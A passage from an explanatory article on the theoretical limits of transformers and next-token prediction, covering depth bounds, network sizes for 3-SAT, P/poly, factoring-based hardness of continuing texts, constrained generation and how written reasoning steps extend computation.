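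Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky found a more general connection in 2024. They compared transformers with a group of computers that exchange messages in rounds, each with much less memory than the input would fill. According to Altabaa and colleagues' summary, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to the number of rounds, and the computers can reproduce a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. The comparison applies to transformers whose attention covers both earlier and later text, and it places no limit on what each computer does between messages. Sanford and colleagues used it to argue that connectivity requires logarithmic depth, assuming an unproved conjecture that the computers need about log n rounds to tell one large ring from two rings half its size.

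Doubling works only if the network can combine partial results before it knows where they will be needed. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently for every polynomial-time computation. Backtracking on a 3-SAT formula is a difficult case, because the next choice depends on which contradiction the earlier choices led to.

### Limits that need no unproved assumption

Without assuming anything about complexity classes, researchers have proved limits on the ability of some narrow networks to compose functions. Composing functions means using the result of one lookup as the input to the next, as in finding the birthplace of Ana's mother in a text that lists people's mothers and then people's birthplaces.

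Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou studied this task for a single layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). The layer has H attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel, vectors of length d, and numbers of p bits. Each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs. They proved that the layer can't answer every question correctly if

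H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The left side is the amount of information that attention can bring back from one of the lists. The right side is the amount needed to describe that whole list, at log₂ n bits per entry. When the layer reads the birthplaces, it hasn't yet found out who Ana's mother is, so the information it brings back has to cover everyone. For random functions and questions, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

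(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

So a layer that can retrieve only half the necessary information is wrong at least one time in six. With a second layer, the network can find the mother and then look up her birthplace.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the limit to more layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer transformer* (2024). Their theorem covers decoders, the transformers in language models, where the computation at each position can use only the text up to that position. To compose L functions in sequence over an input of n tokens, a decoder with L layers needs a width of at least some positive power of n, for any fixed L. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do the same task with an exponentially smaller width.

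This is compatible with the doubling trick, which covers 2^L steps in L layers, because the trick doesn't always work in a decoder. It requires Ana's entry to look up Ben's, which is impossible if Ben's entry comes later in the text. When the text lists the functions in the order of their use, only the final position has access to the entries it needs, and it has to look them up one after another. Chen, Peng and Wu show that a transformer that can look both ways needs exponentially fewer layers for such a task. Proving a similar limit for transformers that look both ways would be much harder. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, such a proof would imply new lower bounds for fixed-depth circuits and be a technical breakthrough.

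### One network and short inputs

The TC0 results all concern inputs of every length. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then every network of fixed depth fails on some sufficiently long list of shuffles, but the theorem doesn't give that length. It can't rule out success up to any particular length, because a large enough table can hold the answers for any finite number of inputs. A real model has a maximum text length, so it only faces a finite number of inputs.

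For a single layer with 100 heads, vectors of length 10,000 and 16-bit numbers, the left side of the inequality is about 16 million bits, so the composition bound applies only to functions with more than about 815,000 entries. Real models also have many layers, and in the theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu, the power of n shrinks as the number of layers grows. For a network with dozens of layers, the theorem therefore requires hardly any width at practical input lengths.

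Experiments can show where a particular network starts to fail. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, to combine lists of 8 to 128 permutations. One version used the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no network of fixed depth can do noticeably better than guessing in one pass on long enough lists. Without written steps, the networks were accurate on short lists, but their accuracy fell towards one in 60 on longer ones. Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists.

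Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including TC0, with the results of trained models. Overall, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. But a theory could correctly predict a failure and still give the wrong reason for it. Several theories predict that transformers can't determine whether a count is odd or even, and the small transformers did fail at this task. However, they couldn't fit even their training examples, which suggests a problem with training instead. The TC0 limit doesn't explain the failure, because TC0 circuits can do this task.

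Exhaustive search needs little depth, because each assignment can be tested independently. A circuit could test all the assignments of a 3-SAT formula in parallel and combine the results with a single OR gate. It would be no deeper for 100 variables than for 20, but it would need to run about 10^30 tests at once.

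## How large a network would have to be

The most obvious design for a network that answers a 3-SAT question in a single token is a circuit that tests every assignment in parallel, with a separate checker for each one.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the checkers make 2^n · m clause checks in total. The table gives the totals for formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable, the hardest ratio. For comparison, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. The last column counts a clause check as one operation.

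| Variables | Clauses | Assignments | Clause checks | Tokens' worth of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | about 1 million | 9 × 10^7 | less than 1/20,000 |
| 40 | 171 | about 1 trillion | 2 × 10^14 | about 94 |
| 100 | 427 | about 10^30 | 5 × 10^32 | about 3 × 10^20 |

The network for 20 variables could even have the architecture of an ordinary transformer. In a common version of the transformer's feed-forward step, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and outputs zero if the sum is negative. There are 9,120 possible clauses over 20 variables, so a vector of 10,000 numbers can record which of them the formula contains. Every assignment violates exactly 1,140 of the possible clauses, one for each choice of three variables. A single unit can check an assignment by giving negative weights to the entries for those 1,140 clauses, so that it outputs a positive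 number only if the formula contains none of those clauses.

About a million such units cover all the assignments. No unit depends on another's result, so the network could spread them over 60 layers, with about 17,500 in each. Each unit takes 10,000 parameters to read the vector and 10,000 to write its result back, so the units take about 21 billion parameters in total. Even with a few more layers to collect the clauses, the network would have fewer parameters than Gemma 4, which has 31 billion. So a model of ordinary size could answer every 20-variable question in one token if its parameters were set correctly, though training might never find that setting.

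For 40 variables, the same design needs vectors of about 80,000 numbers, a trillion units and 1.7 × 10^17 parameters. The clause checks themselves amount to only 94 tokens' worth of operations, and a computer making a billion checks per second would finish them in just over two days. The network has to be so large because a forward pass runs each layer only once per token, so it needs a trillion units to do what the computer can do by running one checker a trillion times. Each unit also reads entries for all 79,040 possible clauses, although the formula has only 171. The way the network organises its work is therefore a bigger obstacle at 40 variables than the amount of work, but at 100 variables the amount alone puts the search out of reach.

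### Smaller but deeper networks

These figures are upper bounds, because a faster algorithm gives a smaller network. One can turn a program into a circuit by laying out a copy of its memory for every step and adding gates that compute each copy from the previous one. The circuit has to be as deep as the program's longest chain of dependent steps.

Schöning's random walk, for example, needs about 3 × 10^12 attempts for 100 variables, each with up to 300 flips. The attempts are independent, so a circuit can run them side by side. Finding a failing clause before each flip takes up to 427 clause checks, so the total is about 4 × 10^17 checks, compared with 5 × 10^32 in the original design. However, each flip in an attempt depends on the one before, so this circuit must carry out 300 flips in sequence, whereas the original design only had to check assignments and combine the results.

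A circuit can't flip coins, but its designer can build in a fixed list of coin flips. A counting argument shows that a suitable list exists:

1. There are fewer than 2^5,600 different formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses.
2. Take a batch of attempts large enough to miss an existing solution at most half the time. With 5,600 independent batches, the chance of missing the solution to any particular formula is at most 2^−5,600.
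3. The average number of formulas that a random list of flips gets wrong is therefore below one, so at least one list gets none of them wrong.

The argument doesn't include a method for finding this list. Including the list makes the circuit at most 5,600 times larger, which is still far smaller than the original design.

The subexponential algorithms of October 2026 also give circuits, and Anthropic's doesn't use randomness, so it needs no such list. These circuits refute the strict form of the argument's fourth step, that answering in one token takes exponentially many parameters. They don't change the figures for 20, 40 or 100 variables, because OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search at those sizes, as Szeider calculated. They also don't give smaller networks for every problem in NP. The best method for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of n numbers add up to a given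 total, still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity.

### A stored table of answers

A network could also avoid the search altogether by storing the answer to every possible question. With three variables there are eight possible clauses. Each is either in the formula or not, so there are 256 formulas, and the only one without a solution is the one that contains all eight clauses. A table of 256 answers is easy to store, but it grows quickly:

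| Variables | Assignments | Possible clauses | Formulas in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | about 4 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | about 10^24 |

Lin and colleagues describe such a table as a tree in which each symbol of the text selects a branch. Looking up an answer takes as many steps as the text has symbols, however hard the question is. The tree can also hold answers that no program could compute.

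For 3-SAT, though, the table is far larger than the set of checkers, because it grows with the number of possible questions rather than the number of candidate answers to one question. There are about 10^208 formulas with 20 variables and 85 clauses, so a model that reliably answers newly generated random formulas of this size can't have memorised them all. It must be doing some computation that works for many formulas.

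### Parameters as a helper table

Most useful networks are somewhere between these two designs. They store something that took a lot of work to find, and use it to answer many questions quickly. The class P/poly describes this arrangement. A problem belongs to P/poly if a polynomial-time program can solve it using a table of polynomial size. The table can vary with input length, but all inputs of the same length must share one.

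A well-known test for prime numbers shows how useful a small table can be. To test a number, a program picks a second number, called a base, and does a short calculation with the two. A prime passes with every base, while an odd number that isn't prime fails with at least three quarters of them. For numbers of up to 32 bits, of which there are about four billion, the bases 2, 7 and 61 are enough to identify every odd number that isn't prime. Finding these bases took some searching, but a program now only needs to store the three of them.

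A model's parameters are like such a table. Training may take months and enormous amounts of data, but it happens before anyone asks a question, and the model uses the same parameters for every question. P/poly is less restrictive than real training because it allows a different table for every input length and doesn't limit how the tables are produced. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Circuits and Karp-Lipton* (2016) gives an extreme case with only one possible input of each length. Storing one bit per length is then enough to answer every question, even if no program could compute the right bit for every length.

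The same lecture notes show that P/poly contains exactly the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. A program can run a circuit described in its table, and a circuit can have a program's table built in. These circuits may get deeper as the input grows, unlike those in TC0. So if networks of polynomial size could solve 3-SAT at every length, 3-SAT would be in P/poly, however deep the networks were. All of NP would then be in P/poly, because 3-SAT is NP-complete.

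### Why small networks for 3-SAT seem unlikely

P ≠ NP alone isn't known to rule out such networks. Even if no fast program solves 3-SAT, there might be a small helper table for each input length, with no quick way to find it. Evidence against such tables comes from a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980 and Michael Sipser then strengthened.

The theorem concerns questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every". A railway planner might ask whether there is a timetable that still works for every breakdown. A harder question is whether there is a timetable such that, for every breakdown, there is a repair plan that works. Questions like these whose checks take polynomial time make up the polynomial hierarchy, which has a new level for each additional alternation. Most specialists expect each level to contain problems that are not in the levels below.

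Small circuits for 3-SAT would make all levels above the second equal to the second. The proof replaces the repair plans with a circuit that produces them:

1. A circuit that answers yes or no can also be used to find a solution. Set the first variable to true and ask whether the rest of the formula still has a solution. If not, set it to false. Then do the same for the next variable.
2. For any given timetable and breakdown, finding a repair plan is an NP problem, so one small circuit could find a plan for every breakdown that has one.
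3. The planner can therefore ask whether there are a timetable and a circuit such that, for every breakdown, the circuit's plan works. This question has one alternation fewer. A faulty circuit can't cause a wrong yes, because the question requires each of its plans to pass a check.

Repeating this step reduces any longer question of this kind to one "there is" followed by one "for every". Specialists think this collapse is unlikely, but no one has ruled it out. A proof that 3-SAT needs circuits larger than any polynomial would also prove P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no efficient algorithm can solve such a problem, including a neural network with any possible set of weights. Fortnow also notes that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks could still work well on the problems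 people care about.

### Satisfiability hidden in the next symbol

Lin and colleagues used this theory to prove a limit on language models. They call a model's parameters compact if the total size grows only polynomially with the length of the text. They define an autoregressive model as one that has compact parameters and computes the exact probability of each next symbol in polynomial time. They compare it with a broader kind of model, which only has to assign a weight to a complete text in polynomial time. Any autoregressive model can also do this, by multiplying its next-symbol probabilities.

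The reverse fails for a simple set of texts. Each text consists of a 3-SAT formula, or a more general formula of true-or-false variables, followed by a satisfying assignment written as ones and zeros. A text of length L has weight (1/3)^(L+1) if the assignment satisfies the formula, and zero otherwise. This weight is easy to compute by checking the assignment. All satisfying assignments of a formula have the same length, so they are equally probable.

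To predict the first symbol after the formula, a model needs to know what fraction of the satisfying assignments begin with a one. Lin and colleagues turn this into a test of satisfiability by adding a variable S at the front. From any formula F, they build the new formula

(S and all the variables of F are false) or (S is true and F holds)

The new formula always has at least one solution, which sets every variable to false. It has a solution beginning with a one exactly when F is satisfiable. If F has N solutions, the probability that the next symbol is a one is therefore N/(N + 1).

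The seven clauses on A, B and C from the beginning have one solution, "all true". The new formula therefore has two solutions, 0000 and 1111, and the probability of a one is 1/2. Adding the eighth clause leaves only 0000, so the probability drops to zero. A model that always computes this probability correctly can therefore decide whether any formula has a solution. Unless NP is contained in P/poly, a model that does this in polynomial time needs parameters whose total size grows faster than any polynomial.

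The problem remains even if the model's probabilities are only approximate. Suppose the new formula has ten more variables, which must be false when S is false but can take any values when S is true. In the seven-clause example, 1,024 solutions now begin with a 1 and only one begins with a 0, so the probability of a 0 is 1/1,025. With the eighth clause, that probability is 1. The model could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction and we could still tell which case holds. With enough extra variables, the same is true for any fixed factor. The result also covers models that give every text some positive probability, as most language models do.

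### How far the theorem reaches

Like the TC0 results, the theorem is about growth over all lengths, so it doesn't give a size for 100 variables. Anthropic's November proof of VP ≠ VNP shows how slowly a bound can grow and still exceed every polynomial. According to Computational Complexity, computing the permanent, a certain sum of products from an n-by-n table of numbers, takes circuits of at least about

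2^((log n)^(4/3))

gates, with an unstated constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, this bound would exceed n³ only for n above 134 million. The best known circuits have about 2^n gates, according to Aaronson, so the true size could be anywhere in between.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. A model with too few parameters must get some formulas wrong, but these could be rare. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of texts that are easy to check cause the same difficulty as theirs.

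### What the alternatives give up

Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model by what they can do and by which sets of texts they can represent. A model must give positive probability to every text in a set and zero to all others to represent that set.

| Model | Compact parameters | Computes a text's weight quickly | Generates text quickly | Sets of texts it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
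| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some of those in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All in P, but none that is NP-complete |
| Latent-variable | Yes | No | Yes | All in NP |
| Lookup | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

The limits in the first two rows assume that NP isn't contained in P/poly. Lookup models are the stored tables, which don't have compact parameters. Lin and colleagues mention a more practical version, in which a network searches an indexed copy of its training data. That copy grows in proportion to the data and doesn't cover every possible text, so it can reduce the computation for some questions but doesn't hold answers to all of them.

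Energy-based models assign a weight to a complete text without first computing next-symbol probabilities. Lin and colleagues show how a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, could do this for 3-SAT. The network has one unit for each possible clause, or about n³ units. Reading a clause switches its unit on, and reading a variable's value switches off the unit of every clause that value satisfies. If any unit is still on at the end, the text gets weight zero. However, generating a text one symbol at a time would require adding up the weights of all possible continuations.

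In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues trained energy-based models from scratch, and these predicted text less well than comparable autoregressive models. They then used an energy-based part to adjust the probabilities of an already trained autoregressive model, which slightly improved predictions with both network types and on all three text collections they tried.

Latent-variable models write hidden symbols before the visible text. The probability of the visible text is then a sum over every hidden text that could have come first, and there may be exponentially many. Hidden symbols add no power if they come after the visible text. The theorem about autoregressive models assumes that the assignment immediately follows the formula, so a model that writes hidden symbols between them can avoid the theorem's limit. Lin and colleagues give the example of language models that write an analysis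 before they continue a text. But to represent a set in their sense, a model only has to give each text in it some chance of appearing, and that chance can be as small as the chance of guessing a satisfying assignment.

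## Texts that are easy to write but hard to continue

Suppose someone asks for two random 100-digit primes p and q, followed by their product, written as [p, q, pq]. A program can write this one digit at a time. To choose the next digit of p, it adds random endings to the digits already written until the whole number passes a primality test, then writes the next digit of that number. About one in 230 numbers of this length is prime, so this doesn't take long. It writes q in the same way and then multiplies.

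Now suppose the request is for [pq, p, q]. The numbers are the same, and a person could still choose the primes first, on scrap paper. An autoregressive model can't, because its probabilities depend only on the text so far, and the text doesn't yet contain the primes. The model could draw a new pair of primes for every digit of the product and keep only pairs that fit the digits already written, but roughly one pair in ten fits after one digit and one in a hundred after two. By the time the product is complete, the model needs a pair with exactly that product, so it has to factor the number.

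### From a correct model to a factoring program

A model that sampled [pq, p, q] correctly could also factor products that other people had made. Suppose N is any product of two 100-digit primes, and the model is given the text "[N," as if it had written that itself. The only correct continuations are the two factors of N in either order, so the model writes them in its next 200 digits. If it takes polynomial time per digit, it is a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

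In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) apply this argument to texts that begin "The prime factors of". They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of the products of two random primes, once the primes are long enough. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because factoring could be easy even if 3-SAT is hard. But it implies that the model fails on almost all long products, whereas the models of Lin and colleagues might fail only on rare formulas.

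Sampling the texts approximately is no easier. A model might write the products that it can factor more often than the others, so the argument has to allow for that:

1. Call a product easy if the model gives the right factors at least once in 1,000 attempts. A program can check each attempt by multiplying, so with 10,000 attempts it can factor almost every easy product.
2. By the assumption, at most about 1% of products are then easy. They make up only 1% of correct texts, however often the model writes them.
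3. For all other products, the model gives the right factors less than once in 1,000 attempts. Its distribution can therefore overlap with the correct one by at most about 1.1%.

A threshold stricter than one in 1,000 brings the overlap closer to 1%. Cao and Vempala state the result as a distance of at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

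The proof gives no minimum length for the numbers. One of Cao and Vempala's examples, 49990139543, is short enough for a program to factor with fewer than 112,000 trial divisions.

### Is factoring still hard?

In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and then its two prime factors, so the page is a text of the form [pq, p, q]. The factors came from factoring software, not from Claude continuing such a text. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors (GPUs), and that the software then ran for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years.

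Each factor has 135 digits, and there are about 3 × 10^132 primes of that length, so the software examined almost none of the candidates. The number field sieve, the best published method for factoring numbers like RSA-896, takes subexponential time. By the usual estimate of its running time, a 2,048-bit number, the kind that protects much internet traffic, would take more than ten billion times as much work as RSA-896. Ivezic (2026) also judged in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2,048-bit numbers were still out of reach for ordinary computers.

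Rumours of a much faster method circulated in November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Aaronson, citing several sources, said OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. A likely source of the rumour was a set of six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, pointed out that these papers prove the number field sieve's running time without relying on unproven assumptions, but don't make it faster.

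On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithm or mention factoring in their statement, so the weaknesses could involve a faster factoring method or something else. The assumption behind the prime-product example is still unproved, but nobody has published a refutation. A fast factoring method would refute the general argument about polynomial-time models, although a network of fixed depth might still be unable to run it in one forward pass.

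### What the failure costs in training

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. The loss on each token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and 2.3 nats when it gave each of the ten digits an equal probability.

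Suppose a model can divide but not factor, and a training text reads [pq, p, q], where p and q are 100-digit primes. There are about 4 × 10^97 such primes, so the model's loss on p is about 225 nats. A model that could factor would have a loss of only 0.7 nats, from not knowing which prime comes first. The first model can still predict all 100 digits of q with almost no loss by dividing pq by p.

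However, it can do this only because the training text supplies the correct p. When the model generates text, it has to write p itself, and dividing by a wrong p doesn't give q. Its near-perfect predictions of q during training therefore don't help it answer the question.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, measured this with primes below 100,000. They trained one network on 100 million texts that begin with the two primes, smaller first, and an identical network on the same texts backwards.

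| Order | Part of the text | Lowest possible loss (nats) | Measured loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first | Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 |
| | Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| | Product | 0 | 4.55 |
| Product first | Product | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| | Larger prime | 0 | 8.41 |
| | Smaller prime | 0 | 0.02 |

After reading the product, the backward network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4,500 equally likely primes. Without the product, the number would have been about 7,900. Once it had read the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly. It also lost about four nats on the product, because it was poor at recognizing which numbers are products of two primes.

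The experiment shows what a network of about 400 million parameters learned to do without written steps. The forward network hadn't fully learned to multiply either. An ordinary program can factor a ten-digit number almost instantly, so the experiment doesn't show that these products are hard to factor.

In a large collection of texts, such a failure hardly affects the average loss. Suppose a billion tokens of ordinary text include 1,000 of the texts with 100-digit primes, with one token per digit. Failing to predict p in all of them would add 225,000 nats to the total loss, or about 0.0002 per token. Papadopoulos and colleagues' English model had an average loss of 2.88 nats per token, so the increase would be less than 0.01%.

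Order also matters for ordinary text, but much less. Reversing the English text raised the loss by 0.76%, to 2.902 nats per token, and reversing French text raised it by 2.65%. A predictor with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss in both directions, because the probability of a whole text can be factored in either order.

### Puzzles, hashes and hidden choices

Many other texts are easier to write than to continue. Someone who makes a Sudoku can fill in the whole grid and then erase most of the numbers. A crime writer can choose the murderer before inventing the clues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever's version of this example, in which a model must work out from the evidence who the murderer is in order to predict the name.

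A program can make a 3-SAT formula with a known solution by choosing values for 100 variables, then drawing random clauses and keeping those that the values satisfy. Seven in eight clauses pass, so a formula with 427 clauses takes about 488 draws. A text that gives this formula and then the values takes little work to write, but continuing it from the formula alone requires a search.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and a good one is designed to leave no practical way to recover an unpredictable input from that string. A writer who already has a password can easily write it and its hash in either order. If the hash comes first, the text is hard to continue, because a model that sees only the hash has to find the password.

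In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses products of primes and hashes to argue that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He adds that people may take hours to write something that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. A commenter objects that a difficult training task doesn't show what a model will learn, and that a model with limited resources would do better to use them on predictable text than on random strings. Yudkowsky replies that he only meant to rebut the claim that models trained on human text can't become more capable than its writers.

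The loss figures support the commenter on long prime products, where a model gains little on average from trying to factor. For somewhat easier problems, Finzi and colleagues found that training can reward a search. They used Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones, computing each new value from the old one and its two neighbours. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that Rule 30 is hard to run backwards. A transformer reached the best possible loss when predicting the row after eight updates, but not when predicting the original row from the result.

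In another test, the model had to predict the result of four updates with h of the 32 starting values hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues consider this consistent with a network that tries all 2^h combinations of hidden values and eliminates those that don't fit the values it has already seen.

They also proved a general result about one-way permutations, which are rules for scrambling n-bit strings that are easy to apply but hard to undo. If such rules exist, the best polynomial-time predictor has a higher total loss when the scrambled string comes before the original than when it comes after, and the difference grows faster than log n.

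A problem designed to be hard may still turn out to be easy. In the 3-SAT formula above, a variable's appearances agree with its chosen value four times out of seven, so counting them hints at the solution. Even careful designs can fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

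### A small network that runs for a very long time

Cao and Vempala's main theorem is that minimising next-token loss can produce a network whose text no small test can distinguish from the training text. Each test takes the text so far and the next k tokens as input, and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the network's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the training text.

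The theorem is about recurrent networks that can run for many internal steps before producing a token. The proof starts from a network that some test can detect with advantage α.

1. A slightly larger network can use the test to improve the predictions. It lists every possible continuation of k tokens and lowers the probability of those that the test recognises as the network's own.
2. This reduces the loss per token by at least α²/4k.
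3. So if the best slightly larger network has a loss less than ε²/4k lower, no test within the size and time limits has an advantage above ε.

Ordinary loss minimisation already finds any improvement that the test would allow, so nobody has to know the test. If the network size is chosen at random in a suitable way, training two networks is enough with at least 90% probability.

The larger network can use the same units for one continuation after another, so it needs few extra units but a lot of extra time. For tests with at most ℓ units and running time τ, the bounds grow like

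size: k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴

running time: τ · (k · 2^k)^(O(k/ε²))

The network's size is polynomial in k, but its running time is exponential. If the unstated constants were 1, then for k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests of 1,000 units, the network would need about a billion units, and the bound on its running time would be about 10^4010 times the running time of the test.

The theorem can hold for prime factors as well because it allows the network exponential time to find them. A small test can multiply the proposed factors and check that they are prime, so the theorem guarantees a fairly small network that passes the test. Cao and Vempala write that exponential time appears inevitable for such texts. For other kinds of text, they expect a network could sometimes avoid listing every continuation, for example by storing partial results. A transformer cannot use the long running time that the theorem allows,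 because its depth is fixed.

The averaging also limits what the theorem guarantees. Texts with 100-digit primes make up only 0.04% of the tokens in the billion-token collection. A model could get every factorisation in them wrong, and this would give no test an advantage above 0.0004. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss for each size, which real training may not do.

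### Conditions on a later part of the text

A prompt is a condition on the beginning of a text, and a model meets it by continuing from there. A condition on a later part can be much harder to meet. Pachet and Roy (2026) show this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* with a model built from a formula. The model writes random values for the formula's variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the model ends the text. Otherwise, it adds one more symbol before ending.

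For the seven clauses on A, B and C, the text ends right after the three values with probability 1/8, because only "all true" satisfies the clauses. If we require the text to end there, the first value has to be "true", and finding this out requires solving the formula. With n variables, the probability of ending there is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. Computing it exactly is therefore as hard as counting the solutions, even though each next-token probability of the original model is easy to compute. Finding the model's most probable complete text is NP-hard, because texts with a satisfying assignment are twice as probable as any others.

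Pachet and Roy apply this to requests for a line of exactly twelve syllables, a particular final rhyme or text that fills a gap. Their proof concerns the worst case and exact probabilities, so it doesn't show that any of these requests is hard in practice. A line of verse usually has many acceptable continuations, and a model can often find one without counting them all.

Blocking unwanted tokens as they come up can distort the probabilities of the remaining texts. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, and a forbidden word follows A nine times out of ten but never follows B. Among texts without the forbidden word, only one in eleven begins with A. But a model that blocks the word only when it comes up still begins with A half the time.

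*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are models and easily checked conditions for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model exactly reproduces the original model's distribution over texts that meet the condition. Generating complete texts with the original model and discarding those that fail the check does give this distribution, but it can take too many attempts. If the texts are random assignments to a 100-variable formula with one solution, finding it takes about 10^30 attempts on average.

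Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by training a second model to approximate the right distribution. The extra loss from using this model to predict correct texts equals the distortion that remains after discarding failures, plus the logarithm of the average number of attempts. So a better second model makes the method faster and more accurate.

### Choosing the solution first in private

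A model can easily write [pq, p, q] if it can first write tokens that the reader doesn't see. It chooses the primes p and q in those hidden tokens, multiplies them, and then writes the product followed by the primes. It can also choose a murderer before writing the clues, or fill in a Sudoku grid before erasing numbers to make the puzzle. Many chatbots already write hidden reasoning before they answer.

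The private tokens have to remain available for as long as the choice matters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, asked models to choose a secret word while a player guessed letters. If the conversation fits two words, a model given only the conversation will assign the same probabilities to its next reply whichever word it chose, so it can't reliably give the answers that word requires. The chat interfaces for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 discarded the hidden reasoning after each turn, and the models lost track of their words. Keeping all the reasoning solves the problem in principle but makes the text very long. A shorter private memory also restored consistency. Similarly, a model that gives a product in one message and its factors in the next needs access to the primes it wrote earlier.

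If someone else chose the primes and gives the model only their product, private tokens don't restore the easy order of choosing the primes first and then multiplying them. The same is true when a model predicts existing text, because the writer's notes are usually missing. The model can still use private tokens to work through a factoring method, but it needs enough of them for every step.

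## What written reasoning steps add, and how many a search takes

A model's layers limit how many steps in a row a single forward pass can take, but the next pass can read the token that the first one produced. If that token records a partial result, the next pass starts from there instead of working it out again. The number of steps in a row can therefore grow with the length of the text while the number of layers stays the same.

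The five cups from earlier have 120 possible arrangements. Suppose a model has a token for each arrangement and writes the new one after every shuffle. In each pass, the model reads the previous arrangement, looks up the next shuffle in the prompt and combines the two, so the thousandth shuffle takes no more layers than the first.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained shallow transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five objects. This was true even of models that learned to predict the intermediate arrangements during training but couldn't read them back. Only the models that wrote the arrangements down solved the task well, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra information in training.

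### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing roughly T tokens, one per gate. The vector for each position in the text stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the feed-forward step applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result as a 1 or a 0. A gate at the end of a chain of 900 others is as easy to evaluate as the first, because its inputs are already in the text. The network needs a fixed number of layers and bits per number, and the length of its vectors grows like log n.

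Much simpler predictors can do the same. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which score each possible next token with a weighted sum of the text so far and choose the token with the highest score. Without intermediate tokens, such a predictor can't tell whether exactly one of two variables A and B is true. It can if it first writes an intermediate token T, which is 1 if A + B is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answers yes if A + B − 2T is at least 1. AND, OR and NOT also need only a weighted sum and a threshold, so a linear predictor can evaluate a circuit one gate at a time. But each position in the text has its own weights, so a longer text needs more of them.

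Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its "length complexity", and it can be surprisingly small. For example, a linear predictor can find out whether an odd number of 15 switches are on by writing the count in binary, starting with the leftmost digit. If 11 are on, it writes 1 because 11 is at least 8, then 0 because the remaining 3 is less than 4, then 1 because 3 is at least 2, and finally 1 because one switch remains. The last digit is 1, so the count is odd. For n switches, the number of tokens grows only like log n, and Malach proves the same growth for learning tasks of this kind.

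### One token for each step of a machine

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so Li and colleagues' transformer needs different parameters for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a single set of parameters can work for every length. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. A Turing machine can run any ordinary program with at most a polynomial slowdown.

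Each token records only what changed in one step: the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next pass reconstructs what it needs from these records. Copying out the whole tape after every step would make the text very long.

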